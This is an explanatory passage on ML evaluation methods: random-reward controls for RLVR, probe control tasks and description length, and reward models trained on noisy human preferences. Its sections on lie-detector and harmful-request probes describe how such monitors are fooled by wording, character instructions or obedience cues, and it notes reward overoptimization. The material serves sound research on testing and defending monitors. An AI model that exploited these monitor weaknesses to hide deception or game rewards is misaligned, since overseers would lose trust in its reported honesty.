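The strongest evidence that contamination isn't necessary comes from Mao and colleagues. They used random rewards to measure what a model could be trained to do without being told which answers are correct. They mainly studied OLMo-2-7B, which has public versions saved throughout its training, and tested it on newly generated arithmetic word problems.

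Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped. By the end of pretraining, the model scored 2.5%, but correct rewards raised its score by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. Soon after the start of *mid-training*, a later phase with more carefully chosen data, it scored 13.5% and random rewards added an average of 26.8 points. Mao and colleagues call these three stages dormant, receptive and autodidactic (self-taught).

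Results from the last stage varied widely, so a single run could easily give the wrong impression. At that early mid-training version, four of eight runs reached between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the other four scored much lower. Across 12 versions from mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three.

Mao and colleagues also trained the versions from just before and just after the start of mid-training on the same responses with the same coin flips. With one set of responses, the later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. With the other set, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9. The same number of correct responses happened to earn a reward for both versions, so the difference came not from that number but from something about the later version.

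In one experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no score in any of 32 runs rose above 23%. Picking the best of many runs inflates the score, but both conditions had 32 runs. The model evidently didn't need to practise on actual problems to improve. They acknowledge that it may only have learned a more reliable way of producing answers.

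Contamination made MATH-500 a poor benchmark for Qwen, but random rewards can raise scores even without contamination. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) regard the mechanism as an open question. The causes may well differ between models.

Researchers also disagree about whether the gains count as improved capability. In the 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues write that gains from random rewards can fail to reflect "genuine capability improvements". Mao and colleagues count a more reliable way of answering as a capability, though not necessarily as knowledge. More reliable answers may benefit a user who needs correct ones, but they aren't evidence that the rewards taught the model any mathematics.

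### Checking a gain from RLVR

Someone who wants to credit a higher score to correct rewards can test the claim in five steps:

1. **Find the original model's best score.** Try several prompts, with and without the chat template and worked examples.
2. **Repeat the training with random rewards.** Keep the questions, settings and number of steps the same. Run it several times and report every run, not just the best, at a step chosen in advance. A run that rewards only the answer format shows how much of the gain comes from that.
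3. **Test on new problems.** Use problems written after the model's release or generated for the purpose, and match the old benchmark's style and difficulty as closely as possible.
4. **Check partial-prompt completion.** Include a recent benchmark and another model for comparison, because some endings are easy to guess. Given 80% of each question, even Llama completed 10% of AIME 2025.
5. **Train at least one other model family.** Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model had used Qwen.

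The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random and other uninformative rewards as standard controls. If they raise a score nearly as much as correct rewards do, the rise is not evidence that the model learned from correct answers. In the original experiment, training with correct rewards raised the MATH-500 score 7.7 points more than training with random ones. That difference doesn't measure how much the model learned from the correct rewards, because the correct-reward run also relied less on code by the end and may have reached its score in a different way.

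If a random-reward run gives no gain, it is more credible that the correct rewards mattered, but this is weaker evidence about contamination. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a later OLMo model, used a random-reward run to check for contaminated benchmarks and found no gains. But the results from OLMo-2 show that random rewards can raise scores in some versions of a model and not in others, even on problems that none of them has seen. Partial-prompt completion is a more direct test for memorized questions.

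## Testing whether a probe reads a concept or memorizes labels

The checks so far judge a model by its outputs, which may not reveal what it represents internally. Researchers study those representations with probes, such as the small classifiers that Zare trained on EEG networks. A probe is trained to detect a concept from the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes while processing an input. Like any other classifier, it can memorize labels or learn a shortcut, so a high score may reflect the probe more than the model.

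### What a high score could mean

To train a probe, a researcher runs labelled texts through the model with its weights fixed and records the activations at one layer. A linear probe is the same kind of softmax classifier used to sort the clothing pictures, but it takes activations as input instead of pixels. A multilayer probe adds one or more hidden layers, so it can fit more complicated patterns.

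A probe that labels 97% of held-out examples correctly may be reading a property that the model has computed. Or the activations may only identify the words in the text, and the probe has learned from its own training labels which words go with which label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input.

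This ambiguity matters most when a probe supports a claim about safety. *Model vs. User* (2026), for example, uses linear probes with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.84 to track ten human values from Schwartz's psychological theory during a conversation with a language model. Other researchers train probes to detect lies or harmful requests. If a lie detector has only learned which topics or instructions accompanied lies in its training data, it will miss lies told in other circumstances, and developers who trust it will overestimate the model's honesty.

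### Hewitt and Liang's control task

Hewitt and Liang tested probes that assign parts of speech, such as noun or verb, to words in context. They used activations from ELMo, an early language model, and about 40,000 training sentences with 45 possible tags. Their *control task* works as follows:

1. Train a probe on the real tags and measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.
2. List every distinct word in the data and draw a random tag for each, with the same tag frequencies as in the real data.
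3. Relabel the data, giving every occurrence of a word that word's random tag, in the training and held-out sentences alike.
4. Train a new probe of the same design on the same activations with the random tags, and measure its held-out accuracy.
5. Subtract the control accuracy from the real accuracy. The difference is the probe's *selectivity*.

If "run" is randomly assigned the adjective tag, it keeps that tag wherever it occurs. The random tags don't follow grammatical rules, so the probe has to identify each word from its activations and memorize that word's tag.

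Zhang and colleagues drew a separate random label for each photograph, so memorizing the training labels did not help on new photographs. In the control task, by contrast, memorization helps because most words in the held-out sentences also occur in the training sentences. The closest parallel to the control task is shuffling diagnoses by patient when the same patients are in the training and test data.

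Hewitt and Liang found that probes with nearly identical accuracy had very different selectivity:

| Probe | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raised its score by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so the small improvement on the real task could easily come from memorization. Cutting the layer to ten units barely lowered the score on the real tags. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, did not help the multilayer probes on this task.

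Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Probes were also trained on an untrained network, which had learned nothing about context, placed on top of ELMo's word representations. They had an accuracy of 96.3% and a selectivity of 20.6, so the second layer was only 0.3 points better in accuracy but 10.8 points better in selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe on the untrained network relied on recognizing words, and that the second-layer probe must have used something else because words are harder to recognize from that layer.

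### Objections to selectivity

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the control task doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the task lacks the ambiguity that makes context necessary. A lookup table with no trained parameters is the best possible solution to the control task. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favors probes that are bad at memorizing, and Pimentel and colleagues ask why that should be desirable, since knowing a language includes having memorized its words.

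The control can be easier than the real task. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, probed two Pythia models at 19 points in training. On two tasks about a word's place in the grammatical structure of its sentence, selectivity was negative at every point. The real labels depended on context, while the control labels depended only on the word, which a probe could easily identify. Selectivity on both tasks still rose steadily during training, so the activations could contain relevant information even when selectivity was negative.

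Pimentel and colleagues also reject the distinction between reading a property and learning the task. They treat probing as an estimate of how much information the activations $R$ carry about the label $T$, for which a probe gives a lower bound:

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activations, and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's expected loss on new examples. A lower loss gives a tighter bound, so on this view researchers should always use the best probe they can train, however complex.

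Yet the same argument makes the amount of information a poor measure of what a model has learned. Different sentences almost never produce identical activations, so a sentence's activations contain the same amount of information about the label as the sentence. A perfect probe would therefore measure how well the text predicts the label and reveal nothing about the model. If a careful reader could spot a lie in a transcript, the information needed to detect it is in the activations whether or not the model represents honesty. The more useful measure is how *easily* a probe can extract the information, and Pimentel and colleagues urge researchers to define ease of extraction more rigorously.

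Selectivity isn't a dependable measure of this either. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, compared three ways of reading parts of speech from the language model GPT-2. Two were ordinary probes. The third, prompting, trained a short prefix of artificial tokens that made GPT-2 itself output the tag. A method that can't learn the task on its own should have high selectivity, and it should also fail on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The two tests disagreed:

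| Method | Accuracy, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Accuracy, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.56% | 40.81 | 38.84% |
| Multilayer probe | 94.01% | 24.43 | 47.89% |
| Prompting | 94.28% | 19.80 | 13.14% |

Prompting was the worst method by selectivity and the best by the random-network test, where its accuracy was barely above the 12.58% from always guessing the most common tag. To explain this, Li, Cotterell and Sachan ran the control task on the random network too. Compared with the trained model, accuracy on the random tags fell from 74.48% to 7.66% for prompting and from 69.58% to 45.71% for the multilayer probe. Control accuracy therefore depends on the model as well as the probe, probably because trained activations make words easier to identify. They also suggest that prompting may fail on random weights because the noise disrupts its training. If so, its low accuracy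 on the random network doesn't show that prompting learns little by itself on a trained model.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a measure that takes account of how much data a probe needs. They imagine one person sending the labels to another who has only the activations. The easier the labels are to predict from the activations, the fewer bits the message takes. The number of bits is the *description length*, and the simpler of their two methods estimates it in four steps:

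1. Divide the examples, in random order, into portions of growing size. Voita and Titov set the boundaries at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% of the data and so on up to 100%.
2. Count $\log_2 K$ bits for each label in the first portion, where $K$ is the number of classes. This is the cost of sending a label with no help from a probe.
3. Train a probe on the first portion and add up its loss, in bits, on the second.
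4. Train a new probe on the first two portions, add its loss on the third, and continue to the end.

If the portions end at examples $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples, and example $j$ has activations $h_j$ and label $y_j$, the total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_i(y_j \mid h_j).$$

As with first-pass loss, this test measures the loss on each label before any probe has trained on it. A probe that finds a simple rule after a few examples has low loss on the remaining labels, while one that has to memorize words one by one continues to have high loss on words it hasn't seen.

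For example, take 800 words with two equally common labels, and a control that gives each distinct word a random label. Sending the labels without a probe costs 800 bits. The losses might be:

| Examples | Loss per real label | Bits, real | Loss per control label | Bits, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.0 (no probe) | 100 | 1.0 (no probe) | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.5 | 50 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 201–400 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.9 | 180 |
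| 401–800 | 0.2 | 80 | 0.6 | 240 |
| Total | | 290 | | 620 |

After training on all 800 words, both probes might score 95% on a test set, so selectivity would be zero. The real labels would still have a much shorter description length because they were much easier to learn. If every occurrence of a word got its own random label, the expected description length would be at least 800 bits, and usually more, because a probe that has memorized noise makes confident mistakes.

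Voita and Titov found a case where accuracy was misleading. A multilayer probe on ELMo's word representations, taken before any processing of context, scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on Hewitt and Liang's random ones. The description length was 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

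Description length doesn't remove the problem that Li, Cotterell and Sachan identified, because the gap between real and control labels still depends partly on how clearly the activations identify words. For the random tags, description length rose from 302 kilobits on the word representations to 717 on ELMo's second layer, as words became harder to identify. Comparing results for the real labels on a trained and an untrained network avoids this problem. When Voita and Titov randomized all of ELMo's weights above the word representations, first-layer accuracy on a different part-of-speech dataset fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but description length rose 53%, from 192 to 294 kilobits.

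### Untrained networks as a baseline

A network with random weights has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on its input, so a probe can score well above chance on them. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), linear probes on a network that designs molecules predicted how drug-like 32,054 molecules were with a score of 0.586, compared with 0.581 for the same architecture with random weights. Only the trained network could generate good molecules, so training clearly had an effect, but the probes were insensitive to it. Their scores therefore weren't evidence for or against learned chemistry.

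*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a significance test. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to photographs in a dead salmon. The test uses the same p-value formula as the shuffled-label control but replaces the shuffles with randomly initialized networks. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of the language model BERT, but the test could not distinguish BERT from 100 randomly initialized versions of it at any layer. For parts of speech, the test could distinguish them only at the middle layers.

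Randomizing all of a model's weights tests whether training contributed anything, while keeping the trained word representations and randomizing only the layers above them tests whether those layers added anything. The same paper ran the second test on a small Pythia model, with a probe that predicted the coordinates of places from their names. The word representations alone gave an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the end of the network, and the trained final layers did significantly better than the random ones. With a fully random baseline, geographic information already in the word representations would have looked like a contribution of the upper layers.

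### Checking a probe for a value

If someone claims that a probe detects a value-related concept such as honesty or harmfulness, the first check is to test it on topics and wordings absent from its training data. With an ordinary train-test split, any shortcut the probe learned in training will also work on the test set.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes that detect harmful requests on datasets the probes weren't trained on. Accuracy was over 98% when the training and test examples came from the same datasets. On two new collections made up entirely of harmful requests, it was between 0% and 43%, so the probes labelled most of them harmless. Accuracy at a fixed threshold can exaggerate such a failure if all the probe's scores have only shifted, so AUC on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests is worth reporting too.

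Two further tests by Wang, Wei and colleagues suggest that the probes had learned style and vocabulary. A classifier that used counts of words and short phrases instead of activations usually scored above 95% on the original datasets. The researchers also rewrote harmful requests to be harmless while keeping their form, such as by replacing "bomb" with "bread" in a request for instructions. The probes still labelled 63% to 92% of these harmless requests as harmful. A word-count baseline takes very little compute and is worth including in any test of a value probe.

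Test data for an honesty probe also has to separate truth from whatever usually accompanies it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested earlier probes on Llama 3.3 70B. The true answers came from the model acting as a normal assistant, and the false ones from the model playing characters such as a flat-earther. Most probes had AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94, but a probe could identify the false answers from the instructions alone. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the character's instructions, one probe's AUC fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and another's from 0.901 to 0.328.

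In another test, the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false one obeyed it. All but one of the earlier probes then scored below chance, which suggests that they partly tracked obedience. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on data that included instructions to answer falsely, so that obedience no longer correlated with truth. Its AUC was 0.976 when both answers were given under the character's instructions. They expect that other confounders remain. Varied training data may help with those too. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four but did poorly on sycophantic lies. A probe trained on every kind of data did well on all of them, but this doesn't show that it would detect a kind of lie missing from its training data.

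The second check is a control task built around whatever the probe could memorize. For an honesty probe, this may be the topic or the character rather than the word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control to activations taken from different positions in a model's reasoning. One version gives all the examples at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, which preserves the position's success rate. Shuffling labels within topics would show whether an honesty probe has learned only which topics contain more lies, just as shuffling within clinics shows whether a cancer model recognizes only the camera.

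The control task that assigns one random label to each topic works only if the same topics appear in the training and test data. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that control tasks are unnecessary when training and test data share no words, because a memorized label is useless for a new word. The same holds for topics, so this control should use an ordinary split, in addition to the main test on new topics.

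The third check is to repeat the probing on randomly initialized copies of the model, with the same texts, layer and probe design. As with label shuffles, 19 copies are enough to reach $p = 0.05$. If accuracy is close to 100% for every network, description length will probably separate them better.

A probe that passes all three checks reads something the model learned in training, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and watch the model's behaviour. *BACH-V* (2026) did this for probes of human values. The probes first distinguished between values in abstract descriptions, concrete events and decisions. When the researchers strengthened or suppressed the activations associated with a value such as equality, the model's interpretations of events and its decisions changed.

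## Testing what a reward model learned from human preferences

A reward model learns from people's choices between two responses. People often disagree about which response is better, whereas the labels used to train a probe usually have a correct value. Developers then train a language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly, so a shortcut or memorized quirk in the reward model can change how the language model behaves.

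### The preference loss

Each training example consists of a prompt, two answers and a label recording which answer a person chose. The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number, the reward $r$. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, converts two rewards into the probability that a person chooses answer A over answer B:

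$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

The loss is $-\ln P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$. If A has a reward of 2.0 and B has 0.5, the predicted probability that a person chooses A is 0.82. The loss is 0.20 if the person chose A and 1.70 if they chose B. This is ordinary cross-entropy with two classes, so the chance-level loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$.

This loss depends only on the difference between the rewards. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020) used it to train reward models on pairs of summaries, then shifted all the rewards so that human-written summaries averaged zero. As with other classifiers, the loss also falls when the model grows more confident about a pair it already ranks correctly.

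Preference pairs often share answers, which can cause a reward model to overfit within a single epoch. For InstructGPT, people ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Nine answers make 36 pairs, with each answer in eight of them. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, shuffling the pairs from all the prompts together made the reward model overfit in one pass, and putting all of a prompt's pairs into the same training step prevented this. First-pass loss on shuffled pairs isn't a reliable estimate of loss on new examples, because the model has already trained on many of the answers.

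### Annotator agreement and the accuracy ceiling

The people who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and researchers on the summarization project agreed with each other 73% of the time. Agreement was lower for HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of conversations from the AI company Anthropic. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers.

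These rates limit how well a reward model can predict a person's choice. Suppose one answer in each pair is truly better, and each annotator independently picks it with probability $a$. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

$$A = a^2 + (1-a)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad a = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

If $A = 0.73$, then $a = 0.84$. A perfect reward model would match a single annotator's choice 84% of the time, because the annotator is wrong the other 16%.

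*TripScore* (2025) uses a three-label version of this formula to evaluate travel plans. Its model agreed with individual people 60.3% of the time, which the formula converts to 68.9% agreement with the true labels.

The formula assumes that annotators are equally likely to make a mistake on every pair. Disagreement could instead come from pairs on which people's tastes or values differ. Suppose everyone agrees on 46% of pairs and people split evenly on the other 54%. Two annotators would still agree 73% of the time, but the ceiling would be much lower:

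| | Equal chance of error on every pair | Even split on 54% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators agree | 73% | 73% |
| Best expected score against one annotator | 84% | 73% |
| Best expected score against the majority of five | 97% | 73% |
| Four annotators split two against two | 11% | 20% |

If a fraction $q$ of annotators would choose the more popular answer to a pair, the ceiling on the reward model's accuracy is the average of $q$ over all pairs, and the rate at which two annotators agree is the average of $q^2+(1-q)^2$. For a given agreement rate, the ceiling is highest when $q$ is the same for every pair and lowest when every pair is either unanimous or evenly split. So 73% agreement puts the ceiling between 73% and 84%.

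InstructGPT's reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of labelers who had contributed training data. This is either close to the best possible accuracy or more than ten points below it, depending on why those labelers disagreed with each other. Collecting labels from four or more people for some of the response pairs would help to tell which. Three aren't enough, because with two options, the rate at which two people agree determines the rate at which three all agree.

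A score above the ceiling is a warning sign. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of preferences between AI-generated graphic designs, has five raters per pair, and on average 74.1% of them side with the majority. *TASTE* treats any model accuracy above 78% as a probable sign of leakage or faulty labels. In datasets where people write their own prompts, though, a model may exceed the ceiling legitimately, by inferring something about a person's tastes from the prompt and so predicting their choices better than another annotator could.

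### Disagreement that isn't error

The evidence suggests that differences in taste explain much of the disagreement between annotators. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Excluding cases with only slight preferences, annotators preferred different answers in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers examined samples of these pairs by hand and found that more than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or a prompt that people could reasonably read in two ways. Errors in the answers contributed to only 14% of the sampled disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other.

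When annotators disagreed about which of two responses was better, standard reward models scored the responses about as far apart as when annotators agreed. This happened even when the models were trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's. A language model trained on such rewards would learn to satisfy one group of users as if nobody disagreed with them.

Some choices may not express a stable preference. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 online workers to choose between pairs of AI answers and justify some of their choices. On four of each worker's 20 trials, the justification page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Workers objected in only 9% of these cases. In another 34.5%, their justification described the answer they had actually chosen, so some workers may have remembered their choice. The experiment suggests that many annotators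 hold their preferences loosely, but it doesn't show that their original choices were arbitrary.

Because disagreement has so many sources, a single "noise rate" for a preference dataset can be misleading. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of HH-RLHF's labels are noisy. If random errors had flipped 39% of the labels, no model could be expected to score above 61% against them. Yet a small reward model that Wu trained on HH-RLHF scored at least 65% on held-out pairs from the dataset. Either the estimate is too high, or much of the supposed noise is predictable from the text.

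### Training on flipped preferences

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) tested how much additional noise reward models can tolerate by flipping preference labels in four datasets and training models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy. They became less confident, with predicted probabilities moving toward 0.5.

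The Bradley-Terry formula explains both effects. If a fraction $p$ of people would choose answer A and someone flips a fraction $q$ of the labels at random, the fraction of labels favouring A becomes

$$p' = (1-q)p + q(1-p).$$

If $q$ is below 0.5, $p'$ stays on the same side of 0.5 as $p$, so the best ranking doesn't change. But the reward gap that best fits the labels, $\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}$, shrinks. For $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.3$, $p'$ is 0.66 and the gap falls from 2.20 to 0.66.

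The percentage of accuracy kept makes the models look more robust than they were, because coin flipping would also keep most of it. A model that originally scored 70% and kept 79% of that would score about 55%, which is only five points above chance, down from 20.

More recent experiments have found a similar pattern. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some or all of the labels with random ones and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. Accuracy was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.4% with a quarter of them random, 75.7% with half random and 53.2% with all of them random. Wu trained two models on HH-RLHF with up to half of the labels swapped. In the smaller model, swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, and swapping 30% lowered it by 4.5 points. But the average reward gap had halved by the time about 16% of the labels were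 swapped in the smaller model and 33% in the larger. A developer who looked only at accuracy could easily miss a serious problem with the labels.

Random flips are also a mild form of noise. Wu found that swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also reports that the accuracy of standard training methods drops sharply when the chance of a flip depends on the pair. Annotators probably make more mistakes on close pairs, so tolerance of random flips is weak evidence of tolerance of real annotation errors.

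Some developers try to find and correct the bad labels. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF in different orders. For each training pair, they averaged the models' reward gaps, meaning the reward for the answer the annotator chose minus the reward for the one the annotator rejected. The average favoured the rejected answer in about a quarter of the pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on only 16% of the 500 validation pairs with the lowest averages, compared with 96% of the 500 with the highest. Flipping the labels of the training pairs with the lowest averages improved the accuracy of models trained on them.

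This method would find many real mistakes, but it can't distinguish them from minority preferences. The ten models learned from the same data and probably picked up the same shortcuts. If they all scored long answers too highly, they would flag a correct label that favoured a short answer as an error, and flipping that label would strengthen the shortcut.

### Measuring what reward models memorize

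Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured counterfactual memorization in reward models directly. They used two datasets in which people talked to language models and judged the answers:

| | PRISM | Community |
|---|---|---|
| Users | about 1,400 | about 770 |
| Preference pairs | 57,900 | 137,000 |
| Source of the answers | 21 language models | One language model |
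| Judgment | A score from 1 to 100 for each answer | The best of four answers |

For each dataset, they trained 25 reward models on overlapping subsets. Each user's data was in the training set for 20 of the models and held out from the other five. The memorization score of a pair is

$$\mathrm{CM} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) \mid \text{in training}\bigr]}_{\text{average over 20 models}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) \mid \text{held out}\bigr]}_{\text{average over 5 models}}.$$

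Three invented pairs show how it works:

| Pair | In training | Held out | CM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user chose a long, helpful answer over a short one | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| The user chose a one-word answer over a long one | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| The user chose one side of a political dispute | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The models predict the first choice well without training on it, but predict the second only if they have trained on it. The third has almost the same score as the first, although the models never learned to predict it. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore analysed the two averages separately as well as the difference.

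Verhoeven and colleagues split the data by user, so the score measures the effect of training on all of a user's choices, not just one. A high score could partly reflect what the models learned about that person's tastes from other conversations. The researchers think this is unlikely to explain much, because the scores varied more within users than between users.

Each model was trained for three epochs to study memorization, although validation results were best after one. Accuracy on held-out data fell from 65% after one epoch to 63% after three for PRISM, and from 72% to 69% for Community. The findings therefore describe models trained for longer than a careful developer would allow.

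To find out what kinds of pairs the models memorized, Verhoeven and colleagues recorded information about the user and how the two answers in each pair differed, such as in length, politeness and whether they refused the request. They then trained a small network to predict the memorization scores from these features and estimated how much each feature contributed. The features explained 39% of the variation in the scores for PRISM and 33% for Community.

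The models fitted training pairs better when the user strongly preferred one answer, but preference strength made much less difference on held-out pairs. The training loss in PRISM took account of preference strength, which may have contributed to the result, but this can't explain the result in Community, where the loss didn't use it. Verhoeven and colleagues call the pattern a misallocation, because they think an ideal model would learn general rules for the easy pairs and memorize only the difficult ones. But a strong preference isn't necessarily easy to predict. The weak effect on held-out pairs suggests that some strong preferences were personal, and a model could fit those only by memorizing them or learning about the user.

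In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorization was which language model wrote the answer. The reward models could recognize the style of the 21 language models and gave some of them consistently higher rewards, in roughly the same order as users did on average. They had learned which language models people usually liked and memorized the exceptions. When a user preferred an answer from a generally unpopular language model, the reward models did much worse on held-out pairs than on training pairs.

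In Community, the reward models did much worse on held-out users with no more than a secondary education. These users wrote English as well as the others and discussed similar topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment aimed at less educated people. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models memorized this trait through the users' prompts and preferences. A simpler possibility is that these users' choices were noisier than the majority's or different from them. Either would make their choices harder to predict and leave more to memorize.

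The reward models relied heavily on length and complexity to judge held-out pairs. They predicted the user's choice well when it was the longer answer, but badly when it was the shorter one, unless they had trained on that pair. They also generalized well to answers that complied with a request, but had to memorize cases in which users preferred a refusal. A language model trained on such rewards could therefore learn to comply with new harmful requests.

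A second analysis used an automated method to find differences between the answers. In PRISM, the chosen answers in the most memorized pairs tended to be short, sometimes a single word. Pairs with middling results both in training and when held out were often about political controversies, where the better answer may depend on the user's views.

Verhoeven and colleagues used small reward models. They started from a language model with 1 billion parameters and trained only a set of added weights, about 2% as many, which tends to cause less memorization than training all the weights. They repeated the PRISM experiment on a model with 3 billion parameters, using fewer training runs. The scores correlated strongly with the original ones, the same features were important, and the larger model memorized slightly more. This gives some support for the pattern, but developers often use reward models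 many times larger. The held-out averages are also imprecise because they come from only five models, and the analysis finds associations rather than causes.

### Designing a better evaluation

An ordinary held-out set contains answers from the same language models as the training set, judged by the same kinds of people, so shortcuts learned in training also work on it. Suppose answers from language model A beat answers from language model B in 70% of pairs. A reward model that recognizes the two styles and always scores A higher will have 70% accuracy on new such pairs, without measuring the quality of any answer. On pairs where A wrote both answers, it will do no better than chance.

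A developer can check for this without collecting new data by reporting accuracy separately for pairs with the same author and pairs with different authors. Reporting the accuracy of two simple rules also helps. One rule always chooses the longer answer, and the other always chooses the answer from the language model with the higher win rate in the training data. If a reward model barely beats these rules, its score is weak evidence that it learned anything else.

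**New users.** Splitting the data by user, as Verhoeven and colleagues did, prevents a model from scoring well on the test by learning the tastes of people in the training data. InstructGPT's developers divided their labelers into five groups and tested reward models on the group left out of training. Accuracy was 69.6% on the held-out labelers, compared with 72.4% on those in the training groups, so the models had learned much more than individual tastes. But all the labelers had passed the same screening test, so accuracy might be lower for people recruited another way. Holding out a whole recruitment wave or country would be a harder test.

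The test set should include answers from language models that contributed nothing to the training data. It should also include answers from a language model trained against the reward model, because the reward model's errors do the most damage there. Stiennon and colleagues compared language models optimized to different degrees against the same reward model. People liked the summaries better after a little optimization. With much more, the summaries got worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

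A reward model's own scores can't show whether it learned human preferences or memorized noise. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had reward models pick the best. The model trained with half of its labels swapped gave its picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, which was inevitable because it was choosing the maximum of more numbers. A reward model trained on the original labels rated those picks no better than random ones.

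In **pairs matched on length and style**, the preferred answer should be no longer or more heavily formatted than the other, or should be the longer one in exactly half the pairs. Stiennon and colleagues built a related test by asking people to make small edits that improved a summary. Their larger reward model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the edits made the summary shorter, those figures fell to 62.6% and 76.4%. The overall score had hidden the model's clear bias toward length. The human figure is essential because removing the obvious cues also makes pairs harder for people, which changes the accuracy ceiling.

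Paraphrasing or translating the answers tests whether a reward model depends on particular words. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) used this test in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* to compare ordinary reward models with implicit ones, which calculate the reward from how much more probable an answer has become during training. The implicit models were usually less accurate than the ordinary ones on paraphrased and translated answers, but did as well or better on mathematics and code. Testing a reward model only on new subjects can therefore miss its dependence on particular wording.

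A shuffled-preference run adapts the shuffled-label control to pairs. The developer swaps the chosen and rejected answers in each pair with probability one half and repeats the training with the same settings. If the pairs come from rankings, the developer should shuffle each ranking and then rebuild the pairs, so that the pairs don't contradict each other. The training loss should stay near 0.693 on the first pass if the pairs don't overlap.

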